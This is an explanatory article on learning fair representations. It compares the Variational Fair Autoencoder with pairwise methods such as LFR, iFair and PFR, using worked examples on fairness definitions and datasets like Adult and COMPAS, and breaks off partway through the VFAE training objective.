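# Fair representations from variational autoencoders with a maximum mean discrepancy penalty, compared with pairwise distance regularisers

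## What a fair representation is, and two ways to define fairness

A fair representation is a recoding of data about people that aims to keep decisions from depending unfairly on a *sensitive variable* such as sex, age or race. For example, a bank might hold each loan applicant's income, occupation, address and sex. Before building a credit model, the bank uses a function to turn each record into a list of numbers, and the credit model takes only those numbers as input. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) set the aim that most later work has kept, which is that the numbers should contain no information about whether a person belongs to the protected group and should preserve as much other information as possible.

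Researchers have built such recodings in two main ways, which mostly serve different definitions of fairness. The first trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress records and reconstruct them, and penalises any difference between the groups' distributions in the compressed code. The second penalises changes in the pairwise distances between people.

### Why deleting the sensitive column fails

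The simplest remedy is to delete the column for sex or race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, reject this "fairness through unawareness" because the remaining attributes often predict the missing one. For example, a postcode can stand in for race, as Ren and MacKay (2019) note in *CSC 411 Lecture 23*. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, connect the problem to redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because their residents are poor or are people of colour, which a lender can do without recording anyone's race. Dwork and colleagues also doubt that deleting the relevant fields from a Facebook profile would hide that a man is gay, since an earlier study had predicted this from the sexual preferences of men's male friends.

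A cautious lender could go further and keep only a few attributes that look safe and relevant. Ren and MacKay describe this as common practice, but dropping attributes reduces accuracy. Ignoring group membership can also lead to bad choices. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which one group steers its most talented students into engineering and the other steers them into finance. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for finance graduates will pick the wrong members of the first group.

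### Who recodes the data, and how to check the result

The case for recoding is strongest when one organisation holds the data and another makes the decisions. Dwork and colleagues separate a trusted data owner from a vendor who need not be trusted. Their example is an advertising network that sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, which a credit-card company used to choose its offers. Zemel and colleagues describe an impartial party that builds the recoding once and many vendors that build their own classifiers on it. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) adds a regulator, to whom the data producer reports fairness guarantees. The producer does not need to know what outcomes the data user will try to predict. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) also considers third parties whose objectives are unknown.

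If the recoding works, nobody has to audit each later model. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) says the producer can release the data to any consumer "without concern", and *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) treats this as the field's main attraction. This is hard to achieve because the recoding must also work for models that do not yet exist.

The *encoder* is the function that recodes a record as a vector z, called the *representation*. A *downstream predictor* is any model that someone later trains on z to make a decision or forecast. A *probe* is a classifier that an auditor trains on z only to predict the sensitive variable s.

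In an early probe, Zemel and colleagues trained a linear predictor of s on the representation and compared its accuracy with that of a linear predictor trained on the original attributes without s. In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) used two probes: logistic regression, which is linear, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can pick up non-linear patterns. The baseline for a probe is the accuracy possible without looking at z. If 70% of the people in a dataset are men, always guessing "man" is right 70% of the time, so a probe with 71% accuracy is barely better than guessing.

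High accuracy from a probe proves that z contains information about s, but low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because a different classifier might extract it. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that downstream users may recover the sensitive variable if their models are more powerful than the models used to obscure it.

### Fairness between groups

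Write y for the true outcome and ŷ for the prediction, each either 0 or 1. *Demographic parity*, which many papers call statistical parity, requires equal rates of positive predictions:

$$\Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 0) = \Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 1)$$

The *demographic parity gap* is the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women would repay it. A lender with perfect foresight would approve those 90 people, and the gap would be 0.30. To approve 90 people with no gap, the lender would have to approve 45 men and 45 women. Even with perfect foresight, it would then refuse 15 men who would repay and lend to 15 women who would default.

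Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity forbids the perfect predictor whenever the outcome correlates with the sensitive variable. Parity also doesn't restrict who is chosen within each group, so the lender could satisfy it by approving 45 men who will repay and 45 women who will not. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy when it is deliberate, because the bad results can be used to justify later discrimination. They add that parity for a group does not guarantee parity for its subgroups.

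*Equalized odds*, the alternative that Hardt and colleagues propose, compares only people with the same true outcome:

$$\Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 0, y) = \Pr(\hat y = 1 \mid s = 1, y), \quad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

For y = 1, the condition requires equal true-positive rates across groups, which here means the share of good payers who get the loan. For y = 0, it requires equal false-positive rates, the share of defaulters who get it. The lender with perfect foresight meets the condition, with rates of 1 and 0 in both groups. The 45-and-45 policy fails because its true-positive rate is 0.75 for men and 1 for women, and its false-positive rate is 0 for men and 15/70, or about 0.21, for women. A weaker condition, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true-positive rates.

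Equalized odds relies on the label y being trustworthy. Ren and MacKay point out that a label may be biased, either because people assigned it by judgement or because society makes it harder for one group to repay. Anyone who suspects this has a reason to prefer demographic parity despite its drawbacks, because parity doesn't use the label.

### Fairness between individuals

*Individual fairness* requires that people who are similar for the task get similar outcomes. Dwork and colleagues state it as a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast outcomes may change as people become less alike. For every two people x and x′,

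$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

Here M(x) is the probability distribution over outcomes for person x, d measures how different two people are with respect to the task, and D measures how different two distributions are. One choice for D is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any one event. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the difference between the two people's approval probabilities. If Anna and Ben are at distance 0.05 and Anna has an 80% chance of approval, Ben's chance must lie between 75% and 85%. The definition uses probabilities because a hard cut-off would give opposite outcomes to two nearly identical people on either side of it.

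A ranking can satisfy a test of group fairness and still look unfair to the individuals in it. In *iFair*, Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) examined a search for "Brand Strategist" on the German job portal Xing. The top ten results satisfied a test of gender parity, but a man with values of 139 for work experience and 25 for education ranked fifth, while a woman with 123 for work experience and 56 for education ranked thirtieth.

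The weak point of the definition is the distance d. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they concede that justifying the assumption that such a distance is available is among the hardest parts of their framework. Later pairwise methods differ largely in what they use instead of d.

Experiments usually measure individual fairness by *consistency*, or yNN, which Zemel and colleagues introduced. In the form that Lahoti and colleagues use, after correcting a small error in the original formula, it is

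$$\text{yNN} = 1 - \frac{1}{Nk} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j \in \text{kNN}(i)} |\hat y_i - \hat y_j|$$

where N is the number of people and kNN(i) is the set of the k people closest to person i on the non-sensitive attributes. A score of 1 means that everyone gets the same prediction as their neighbours. A model that refuses every applicant also scores 1, so consistency means little without accuracy beside it.

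Neither kind of fairness guarantees the other. If most members of one group lie far from most members of the other under d, individual fairness allows the groups to have very different approval rates. Making the rates more similar can mean treating people who are close under d differently. Ren and MacKay list equalized odds under individual fairness, whereas Lahoti and colleagues, like most authors, count it as a group criterion.

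### How an ordinary variational autoencoder works

The group-based methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. The original VAE, which does not address fairness, learns a compact code for each record in four steps.

1. The encoder, a neural network, reads a record x and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of the code. Each person thus gets a small Gaussian cloud, written q(z | x), instead of a single point.
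2. The program draws random noise ε from a standard normal distribution and computes a code z = μ + σε. With the randomness confined to ε, training can work out how a small change in μ or σ would affect the result and adjust the encoder accordingly.
3. The decoder, a second network, reads z and outputs a distribution over possible records, p(x | z). If the attributes are yes-or-no questions, it gives a probability of "yes" for each.
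4. Training adjusts both networks to raise the following lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

$$\log p(x) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \text{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The first term on the right is higher when the reconstruction is more accurate. If the true answer to a question is "yes", a decoder that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 adds log 0.9, about −0.11, while a probability of 0.5 adds −0.69. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It compares the person's cloud with a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard Gaussian centred on zero. For each coordinate it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²). This is zero for a cloud with μ = 0 and σ = 1. Moving the centre to 1 raises it to 0.5, and shrinking the cloud to σ = 0.1 around zero raises it to about 1.8. Training therefore keeps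 a detail in the code only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the divergence.

Training uses a lower bound on log p(x) because computing the exact value requires an integral over all possible codes, which is intractable for neural networks. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the bound falls short of log p(x) by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the record. Raising the bound therefore improves both the model of the data and the encoder.

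This objective does not discourage the code from carrying information about s. If a person's sex helps the decoder to reconstruct occupation and marital status, an ordinary VAE tends to encode it, even when the record has no column for sex. The Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE) of Louizos and colleagues gives s to both networks as a separate input and adds a penalty on the difference between the groups' codes.

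### The datasets that recur

Most of the experiments use some of the following four datasets.

- **Adult** comes from 1994 US census data. It has 48,842 records, or 45,222 after a common form of preprocessing, according to the review *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive variable is usually sex.
- **German credit** describes 1,000 bank account holders with good or bad credit. Zemel and colleagues take age as the sensitive variable.
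- **Heritage Health** covers 147,473 patients. The task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the sensitive variable is being over 65. Only 15% of the patients did, so a model that always predicts "no" is 85% accurate.
- **COMPAS** describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk-assessment system of that name scored in 2013 and 2014, as *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) reports. The task is to predict re-arrest within two years, usually with race as the sensitive variable.

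Results on the same dataset are not always comparable. For COMPAS, *Algorithmic Fairness* reports 6,167 people and Lahoti and colleagues report 6,901, while *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) lists 18,610 records. The VFAE paper gives age as the sensitive variable for Adult and gender for German credit, but the earlier paper whose data splits it reuses has them the other way round. The VFAE paper's plot of Adult colours the points by sex, so the most likely explanation is a mistake in the text. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed more than two hundred datasets and found that Adult, COMPAS and German credit were the most popular, but questioned whether these three are suitable as general-purpose benchmarks.

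The groups also differ in their true outcomes. Lahoti and colleagues report that 12% of women and 31% of men in Adult are in the high-income class, so even a perfect predictor would have a demographic parity gap of 0.19. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves more generally that, when test data follow the same distribution as training data, a representation cannot remove the sensitive information that ordinary training would have encoded without harming performance.

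### Which idea came first

The pairwise idea came first. Dwork and colleagues described it in a 2011 manuscript and presented it at a conference in 2012, as a condition on decisions for a given set of people. In 2013 Zemel and colleagues proposed learning a fair recoding that also applies to people outside the training data. Their method penalises differences between groups in the code and relies on faithful reconstruction to promote individual fairness. The VFAE followed in November 2015, almost a year before Hardt, Price and Srebro published equalized odds.

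The best-known pairwise representation learners came later still, so the VFAE paper could not have compared its model with them. iFair appeared in June 2018. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum) introduced Pairwise Fair Representations (PFR) in July 2019.

The VFAE's penalty encourages demographic parity, because if the codes of two groups have the same distribution, any predictor that sees only the code must approve both groups at the same rate. iFair's objective targets individual fairness and deliberately omits group fairness. The iFair paper proposes meeting any legal requirement on group rates afterwards, by adjusting the predictor's outputs. PFR brings the two kinds of fairness somewhat closer, because it can link people in different groups whom human judges consider equally deserving, and pulling those pairs together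 also draws the groups closer.

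## Pairwise distance regularisers: how they work

A pairwise distance regulariser measures how much encoding changes the distance between two people, and training penalises the sum of these changes over pairs. The 2012 framework of Dwork and colleagues learns no encoder and imposes a hard limit on every pair. Three later models use penalties instead, but only iFair is a pairwise distance regulariser in the strict sense. Learned Fair Representations (LFR), the 2013 model of Zemel and colleagues, penalises differences between group averages, and PFR pulls selected pairs together whatever their original distance.

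### A hard limit for every pair

Dwork and colleagues look for the cheapest decision rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Write V for the set of people, μₓ for the probability distribution over outcomes that person x faces, and L(x, a) for the decision-maker's loss when x gets outcome a. The problem is then

$$\min_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in V} \, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu_x} L(x, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\mu_x, \mu_{x'}) \le d(x, x') \;\; \text{for all } x, x' \in V$$

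The loss matters because even a lottery that gives everyone the same odds satisfies the condition. Decision-makers choose their own loss, so two lenders can use the same distance d and still pursue different customers.

For a yes-or-no decision with total variation distance, the condition amounts to two linear inequalities per pair. The expected loss is also linear in the probabilities, so a linear-programming solver can find the optimum. Suppose a lender wants to approve one applicant and refuse another, and loses 1 for each wrong decision. The distance between the applicants is 0.2, so their approval probabilities, p₁ and p₂, can differ by at most 0.2. The expected loss, (1 − p₁) + p₂, is therefore at least 0.8. The lender can reach this minimum by approving the first applicant 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time, or by always approving the first and approving the second 80%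 of the time.

Total variation never exceeds 1, so d has to run from near 0 for similar people to near 1 for very different ones. Dwork and colleagues also propose a measure based on the ratio of two probabilities, which lets d take any non-negative value. Under that measure, a distance of 0.1 means that one person's chance of any outcome can be at most e^0.1 times the other's, or about 10.5% higher.

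A year later, Zemel and colleagues pointed out two gaps in the framework. It takes d as given, and its solution is a table of probabilities for the people in V, with no entry for new applicants. Dwork, Pitassi and Zemel worked on both papers.

### LFR: group averages and reconstruction

LFR fills both gaps by learning a function that applies to anyone. It uses K *prototypes*, which are artificial records v₁, …, v_K whose values training chooses. The encoder assigns person i to prototype k with a probability that falls with distance:

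$$u_{ik} = \frac{e^{-d_{ik}}}{e^{-d_{i1}} + \dots + e^{-d_{iK}}}, \qquad \text{where } d_{ik} \text{ is the distance from person } i \text{ to prototype } k$$

This formula is a *softmax*. With two prototypes at distances 1 and 2 from a person, the exponentials are 0.37 and 0.14, so the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. The K probabilities form the person's representation.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms, L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y.

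- **Fairness, L_z.** For each prototype, take the average assignment probability in the protected group and in the rest of the population. L_z adds up the absolute differences between the two averages.
- **Reconstruction, L_x.** The model rebuilds each record as the weighted average of the prototypes, x̂ᵢ = Σₖ uᵢₖvₖ. L_x is the total squared error.
- **Prediction, L_y.** Each prototype carries a number wₖ between 0 and 1, and the prediction for a person is Σₖ uᵢₖwₖ. L_y is the usual log loss against the true outcomes.

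The fairness term, L_z, compares group averages, not pairs of people. Suppose there are two prototypes. One man is assigned to the first with probability one, another man is assigned to the second with probability one, and two women each have probability one half for both prototypes. The group averages match, so L_z is zero however similar or different the four people are. LFR's own predictor is linear in the probabilities, so it gives both groups the same average score, but a non-linear downstream predictor could still tell the men from the women.

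In LFR, the reconstruction loss L_x serves as a proxy for individual fairness. Zemel and colleagues argue that using one mapping for everyone in a group gives nearby inputs similar representations, and they attribute LFR's high consistency scores to the information it preserves about each record. The link is indirect because L_x compares each person only with their own reconstruction.

The distance in LFR is a weighted sum of squared differences between attributes. LFR learns the weights during training, along with the prototypes and the wₖ. The final model learns separate weights for the two groups, so a man and a woman with identical non-sensitive attributes can receive different representations. Zemel and colleagues intended this, giving the example of one community where economics grades predict success at university and another where excellence in sport does. In the Adult data, the weights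 for men and women differed most on "never married", which had a larger weight for women.

### iFair: preserving distances

iFair drops the group term and the prediction term and puts pairs into the objective directly. Lahoti and colleagues call an encoder φ individually fair if, for every pair of people,

$$\left| d(\varphi(x_i), \varphi(x_j)) - d(x_i^*, x_j^*) \right| \le \epsilon$$

where x* is the record without its sensitive attributes and ε is a tolerance. Two people with the same qualifications must therefore get nearly the same code even if they differ in sex or ethnicity.

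The 2012 condition applies to decisions, while this definition applies to codes and restricts them in both directions. Dwork and colleagues allow a rule to treat very different people alike, but an iFair encoder breaches the definition if it places similar people far apart or different people close together.

Training works as follows.

1. The program measures the distance between every two people on their non-sensitive attributes. These are the target distances.
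2. It assigns each person to K prototypes with the same softmax as LFR. The distance is a weighted Minkowski distance, normally with p = 2, which makes it Euclidean distance with a weight αₙ for each attribute:

$$d(x_i, x_j) = \left[ \sum_{n} \alpha_n (x_{i,n} - x_{j,n})^p \right]^{1/p}$$

3. It computes the code zᵢ = Σₖ uᵢₖvₖ. This is the quantity that LFR uses as a reconstruction, so an iFair code has as many columns as the original record.
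4. It computes a data loss and a fairness loss, the second over all pairs:

$$L_{\text{util}} = \sum_{i} \|x_i - z_i\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{fair}} = \sum_{i,j} \left( d(z_i, z_j) - d(x_i^*, x_j^*) \right)^2$$

5. It adjusts the prototypes and the attribute weights to reduce λL_util + μL_fair. The optimiser is L-BFGS, which uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves and chooses its steps accordingly.

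The tolerance ε does not appear in the loss. A trained encoder satisfies the definition only if ε is at least as large as its largest deviation on any pair, and the sum of squares can be small even when a few deviations are large.

The encoder has few parameters. Adult has 101 columns once each category becomes its own yes-or-no column, so with ten prototypes there are 1,010 prototype values and 101 weights. Lahoti and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes and kept the best of three runs, since the result depends on the random starting point. They also compared *iFair-a*, which starts all the weights at random, with *iFair-b*, which starts the weights on sensitive attributes near zero.

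iFair needs no outcome labels, and nobody has to declare in advance which group needs protection. A job portal could treat women as the protected group for some searches and men for others. However, the data loss covers every column, including the sensitive ones, so it rewards codes from which someone could reconstruct a person's sex.

Descriptions of iFair differ on how to measure the target distances. The original paper applies the learned weights to both records and codes. Setting every weight to zero would then make all distances and the fairness loss zero, while giving everyone the same code. Only the data loss penalises this. Lahoti's doctoral thesis (2021) uses the weighted distance for records and an ordinary distance for codes, but all-zero weights would still bring the fairness loss to zero.

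*FairDiverse* (2025), a toolkit for research on search and recommendation, includes a working version of iFair. The code, whose listed author is Lahoti, computes the target distances once from the non-sensitive columns, before it draws any weights, so training cannot shrink the targets. It keeps every weight between 0 and 1 and starts those for sensitive columns at 0.0001. It also measures all pairs at the outset. The model avoids a quadratic number of comparisons, as the iFair paper says, only in the assignment step, where the encoder compares people with prototypes.

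### A worked example with three people

Anna has worked for 1 year, Carla for 2 and Ben for 5. Years of work is the only non-sensitive attribute, with a weight of 1, and sex has a weight of 0. There are two prototypes, at 1 year and 5 years.

Carla is 1 year from the first prototype and 3 from the second, so the softmax gives her probabilities of 0.881 and 0.119. Her code is 0.881 × 1 + 0.119 × 5, or about 1.48. The same calculation gives 1.07 for Anna and 4.93 for Ben.

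| Pair | Distance before encoding | Distance after encoding | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Carla | 1 | 0.405 | 0.354 |
| Carla and Ben | 3 | 3.451 | 0.204 |
| Anna and Ben | 4 | 3.856 | 0.021 |

The squared changes add up to 0.579. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the fairness loss is about 1.16. The data loss, leaving out the sex column to keep the arithmetic short, is 0.28, nearly all of it from Carla. With λ = μ = 1, the total is 1.44. L-BFGS would now adjust the prototypes and weights to reduce this total.

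Most of the fairness loss comes from Anna and Carla, whose codes are too close together. Only Carla and Ben, whose codes are too far apart, would violate a one-sided limit on the same distances.

The example also shows why the weight on sex matters. If women are recorded as 0 and men as 1, and the first prototype is a woman and the second a man, then raising the weight from 0 to 1 changes Carla's code for years of work to 1.41. A man with the same two years would get 1.68, because he is closer than Carla to the male prototype, who has five years.

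### PFR: pulling linked pairs together

A perfect iFair encoder would keep Carla three years behind Ben. If women in this town have shorter careers because employers used to turn them away, the encoder would preserve the effect of that discrimination. Lahoti and colleagues designed PFR for such cases. PFR adds a *fairness graph*, in which each edge links two people who are equally deserving for the task.

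The edges can come from three kinds of human judgement. Judges can say whether two people are similar for the task. They can also sort people into classes, such as levels of suitability for a job, and the program links everyone in the same class. When groups are hard to compare, judges can rank people within each group, and the program links people from different groups who fall in the same quantile of their own group. If Carla is in the top half of the women and Ben is in the top half of the men, a graph based on halves links them despite the three years between them.

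The experiments used more indirect sources.

- For synthetic data on university admissions, a program stood in for the judge. It used a separate logistic regression for each group and called two applicants similar if their predicted probabilities fell in the same quantile. It answered for 5,538 of the 360,000 possible ordered pairs.
- For data on crime in US communities, Lahoti and colleagues collected residents' ratings of safety from the website Niche, on a scale of one to five stars, for about 1,500 of some 2,000 communities. They concede that residents tend to view their own neighbourhood favourably, which may bias the graph towards African-American neighbourhoods.
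- For COMPAS, they ranked defendants within each racial group by the risk scores of the company Northpointe, which come from an undisclosed algorithm, and linked equal quantiles.

Nobody in these experiments judged a pair of people directly, although the case for PFR rests on how easy such judgements are.

PFR combines the fairness graph with a second graph that links each person to their nearest neighbours on non-sensitive attributes. In this second graph, an edge has weight exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/t), so closer neighbours count for more, and t sets how fast the weight falls. Writing W^X for the weights in the neighbour graph and W^F for those in the fairness graph, PFR minimises

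$$(1 - \gamma) \sum_{i,j} \|z_i - z_j\|^2 \, W^X_{ij} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} \|z_i - z_j\|^2 \, W^F_{ij}$$

The first term keeps neighbours in the data close, and the second brings equally deserving people together. The terms conflict when the graphs link different people, and a weight γ between 0 and 1 sets the balance. In the example, the first term pulls Carla towards Anna and the second pulls her towards Ben. Neither term has a target distance, and pairs without an edge in either graph contribute nothing.

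Giving everyone the same code would make both terms zero, so PFR needs a constraint. The code is a linear function of the record, z = Vᵀx, and the columns of V must have length 1 and be perpendicular to each other. For each graph, let the Laplacian L be the diagonal matrix of the row sums of W, minus W itself. If X holds one person's record in each column, then

$$\sum_{i,j} \|z_i - z_j\|^2 \, W_{ij} = 2 \, \text{Tr}(V^\top X L X^\top V)$$

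The best V therefore consists of the eigenvectors of X((1 − γ)L^X + γL^F)Xᵀ that have the smallest eigenvalues, one for each dimension of the code. A standard solver finds them without the random restarts that iFair needs. The user encodes a new person by multiplying their record by Vᵀ, so PFR needs fairness judgements only for some of the people in the training data. Lahoti and colleagues also derive a non-linear version but report results only for the linear one.

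The paper first imposes the constraint on the codes and then moves it to V, where it fixes the directions of the projection but not how widely the codes spread. As a result, if some attribute has the same value for everyone, projecting onto it gives everyone the same code at zero loss. A user would have to remove such attributes first to prevent this.

### Where the similarity measure comes from

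All of these methods depend on a judgement about which people are similar. The main objection, given in lecture slides from the University of Waterloo, is that every classifier is fair under some distance d, and the right d may be harder to learn than a good classifier. For example, a lender who approves every man and refuses every woman satisfies the Lipschitz condition if d puts each man at distance 1 from each woman. Zemel and colleagues made a similar objection in 2013, that the 2012 framework partly reduces the problem of fairness to finding a fair distance.

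Dwork and colleagues respond that institutions already use such measures, often without publishing them. Lenders use credit scores, colleges combine grades with test results, and some admissions offices add points to the scores of certain students. Publishing the measure would let people dispute and refine it. Dwork and colleagues expect machine learning to help determine distances between members of the same group, but they think comparisons across groups may need human insight.

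They also suggest asking an expert panel about a limited number of pairs and extending the answers to the rest. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum took up a version of this idea in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018). Their learning algorithm can query the measure only a bounded number of times, and it is meant to satisfy a new notion of fairness that they call metric multifairness.

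LFR and iFair need no panel because they compute distances from the columns of the data. This is practical, but whoever prepares the data must choose the distance measure and decide which columns are sensitive. Lahoti and colleagues say that attributes correlated with the sensitive ones are usually not listed as sensitive themselves. An unlisted postcode would then count towards similarity even where it reveals ethnicity. Lahoti's thesis recommends near-zero weights for such attributes, but neither term of the iFair loss measures their correlation with the sensitive variable.

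The target distances also depend on how attributes are scaled. The iFair experiments rescale attributes to unit variance. Two people who differ on a yes-or-no attribute are then 2 units apart on it if half the population has it, but about 10 units apart if only 1% do. As a side effect, rare categories can dominate the target distances.

PFR asks people for comparisons instead of numbers. An experienced recruiter may know that a programming-languages researcher is as strong as a machine-learning researcher with many more citations, because the two fields have different publication habits. The recruiter can easily link the two researchers but would find it difficult to write that knowledge as a formula over citation counts. The same reasoning applies to university applicants who could not afford to retake an admissions test. Dwork and colleagues had already suggested a similar idea in 2012,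 adjusting d so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group.

This answer addresses the difficulty of stating a measure better than it addresses the charge of circularity. A biased lender could draw edges only between people it already treats alike, and every decision would then agree with the graph. The COMPAS graph is also built on the assumption that defendants at the same rank in their own groups are equally deserving, whatever their true risk. Anyone who thinks decisions should depend on true risk would reject many of its edges. PFR still needs an attribute distance to find each person's neighbours.

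An advantage of an edge over a formula is that it is a specific claim about two people, which others can dispute directly. Lahoti and colleagues assume that judges would largely agree on these claims, and accept that PFR loses its advantage over other methods where judges do not.

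## The Variational Fair Autoencoder: how it works

The Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE), which Louizos and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2016, is designed to learn a code whose distribution is the same in every group. It learns from records that each include a value of the sensitive variable s and usually an outcome label y, and it needs no judgement about which people are similar. The method starts with an autoencoder that takes s as a separate input, adds a second layer to preserve information about the label, and then penalises any remaining difference between the groups.

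### A decoder that already has the sensitive variable

The simplest version uses no labels. It treats each record x as the product of two independent sources. One is s, which the data contain. The other is a code z, which stands for everything else about the person and follows the same standard Gaussian distribution whatever the value of s:

$$z \sim p(z), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid z, s)$$

The encoder reads x and s and outputs a Gaussian cloud q(z | x, s), and the decoder reads z and s. Training raises a lower bound of the same form as in an ordinary VAE:

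$$\log p(x \mid s) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x, s)}[\log p(x \mid z, s)] - \text{KL}(q(z \mid x, s) \,\|\, p(z))$$

Giving s to the decoder removes the incentive to store it in z. Suppose an ordinary VAE stores sex in one coordinate of the code by moving men's clouds to 1 and women's to −1. This adds 0.5 to each person's KL divergence, so it raises the bound only if it improves the reconstruction of occupation, marital status and other columns by more than 0.5. In the VFAE, the same move still adds 0.5 to the KL divergence but doesn't improve the reconstruction, because the decoder already has s. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) give the same explanation for a related model in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*.

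In theory, this is enough to make the code independent of s. If the model fits the data perfectly, and the encoder outputs exactly the distribution of codes that the model implies for each record, then averaging the clouds of everyone in a group gives back the prior:

$$\int q(z \mid x, s) \, p(x \mid s) \, dx = p(z) \quad \text{for every } s$$

Wang, Koike-Akino and Erdogmus (2018), in *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders*, also conclude that an optimal encoder would produce codes independent of s. In practice, they often find that trained encoders produce codes that correlate significantly with s, which they attribute to the limits of the networks and to training that falls short of the optimum. They examine a larger weight on the KL term as a remedy, but this pulls the distribution of codes for every input towards the same prior and so removes information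 about x as well as s. Moyer and colleagues call the independent prior "a willful model misspecification", since the codes of an arbitrary encoder probably do depend on s, but they consider it reasonable because the designer wants independence.

Because the encoder also reads s, a man and a woman with identical non-sensitive attributes can receive different codes, as they can in the final version of LFR. Encoding a new applicant also requires knowing the applicant's sex, which may be expensive to collect or legally risky to share, as Moyer and colleagues point out. Their own encoder needs s only during training. Wang and colleagues also tested encoders without s, but they warn that leaving it out may make it harder to remove information about s.

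### A second layer that keeps the label

Removing s can also remove information that a lender wants about y. If s and y correlate, part of what the record reveals about y is also information about s. The decoder already receives s, so training tends to drop that part from z. The unsupervised objective also gives no special weight to the remaining details that predict y. Louizos and colleagues warn that the resulting code can be random or degenerate with respect to y.

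Their answer is to put the label into the model. They rename the representation z₁ and add a further code, z₂:

$$y \sim \text{Cat}(y), \quad z_2 \sim p(z_2), \quad z_1 \sim p(z_1 \mid z_2, y), \quad x \sim p(x \mid z_1, s)$$

Here Cat(y) is a distribution over the possible labels. For the Adult data, the model first draws a label, such as "earns more than $50,000", and a code z₂ for the variation among people with that label. Together they determine a distribution over z₁, and z₁ and s then determine a distribution over records. Because z₁ depends on y, training encourages z₁, the code that downstream predictors use, to keep information about the label.

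Inference runs in the opposite direction from generation. One encoder maps x and s to a distribution over z₁, a logistic regression classifier q(y | z₁) predicts the label from z₁, and another encoder maps z₁ and y to a distribution over z₂. For Adult, each of the two encoders and two decoders has one hidden layer of 100 units, and z₁ and z₂ have 50 coordinates each. For the much smaller German credit data, the hidden layers have 60 units, and z₁ and z₂ have 30 coordinates each.

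Even with the second layer, the model can preserve only the part of y that s does not determine. For example, if every man repaid and no woman did, a code independent of sex would contain no information about repayment, whether or not the model was trained with labels.

The design extends a model from *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014). They trained an ordinary VAE, then trained a second one on its codes with the class label as an extra source. For images of handwritten digits, the label identified the digit and the remaining code captured the handwriting style. Louizos and colleagues train both layers together because the first layer, if trained alone, could discard information about the label before the second layer had any influence. Joint training also guides z₁ towards the parts of the record that matter for prediction.

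### What training maximises

For a person whose label is known, the lower bound is, apart from a constant,

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathbb{E}[\log p(x \mid z_1, s)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(q(z_2 \mid z_1, y) \,\|\, p(z_2))] + \mathbb{E}[\log p(z_1 \mid z_2, y) - \log q(z_1 \mid x, s)]$$

- The reconstruction term, log p(x | z₁, s), works as in an ordinary VAE. For the fairness datasets, Louizos and colleagues turn every column into yes-or-no questions.
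- The KL term keeps the cloud for z₂ close to a standard Gaussian.
- The last expectation compares the encoder's cloud for z₁ with the cloud that the model expects for someone with this label and this z₂. It does the job of the KL divergence in an ordinary VAE, except that the target now depends on the label.

Suppose that in one coordinate the target cloud has a standard deviation of 1 and is centred on 1 for high earners and on −1 for everyone else. Moving a high earner's code from 1 to −1 would lower log p(z₁ | z₂, y) by 2, so training tends to separate the codes of the two classes.

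If the label is missing, the model uses the classifier's predictions instead. It computes the terms for each possible label, weights them by q(y | z₁), and subtracts the KL divergence between q(y | z₁) and the prior distribution of labels. This bound, 𝓛ᵤ, lets the model train on data from people without labels.

The classifier does not appear in 𝓛ₛ at all, so it would learn nothing from the known labels. Louizos and colleagues follow Kingma and colleagues in adding a term for this, with weight α:

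$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{VAE}} = \sum_{\text{labelled}} \mathcal{L}_s + \sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \mathcal{L}_u + \alpha \sum_{\text{labelled}} \mathbb{E}[\log q(y \mid z_1)]$$

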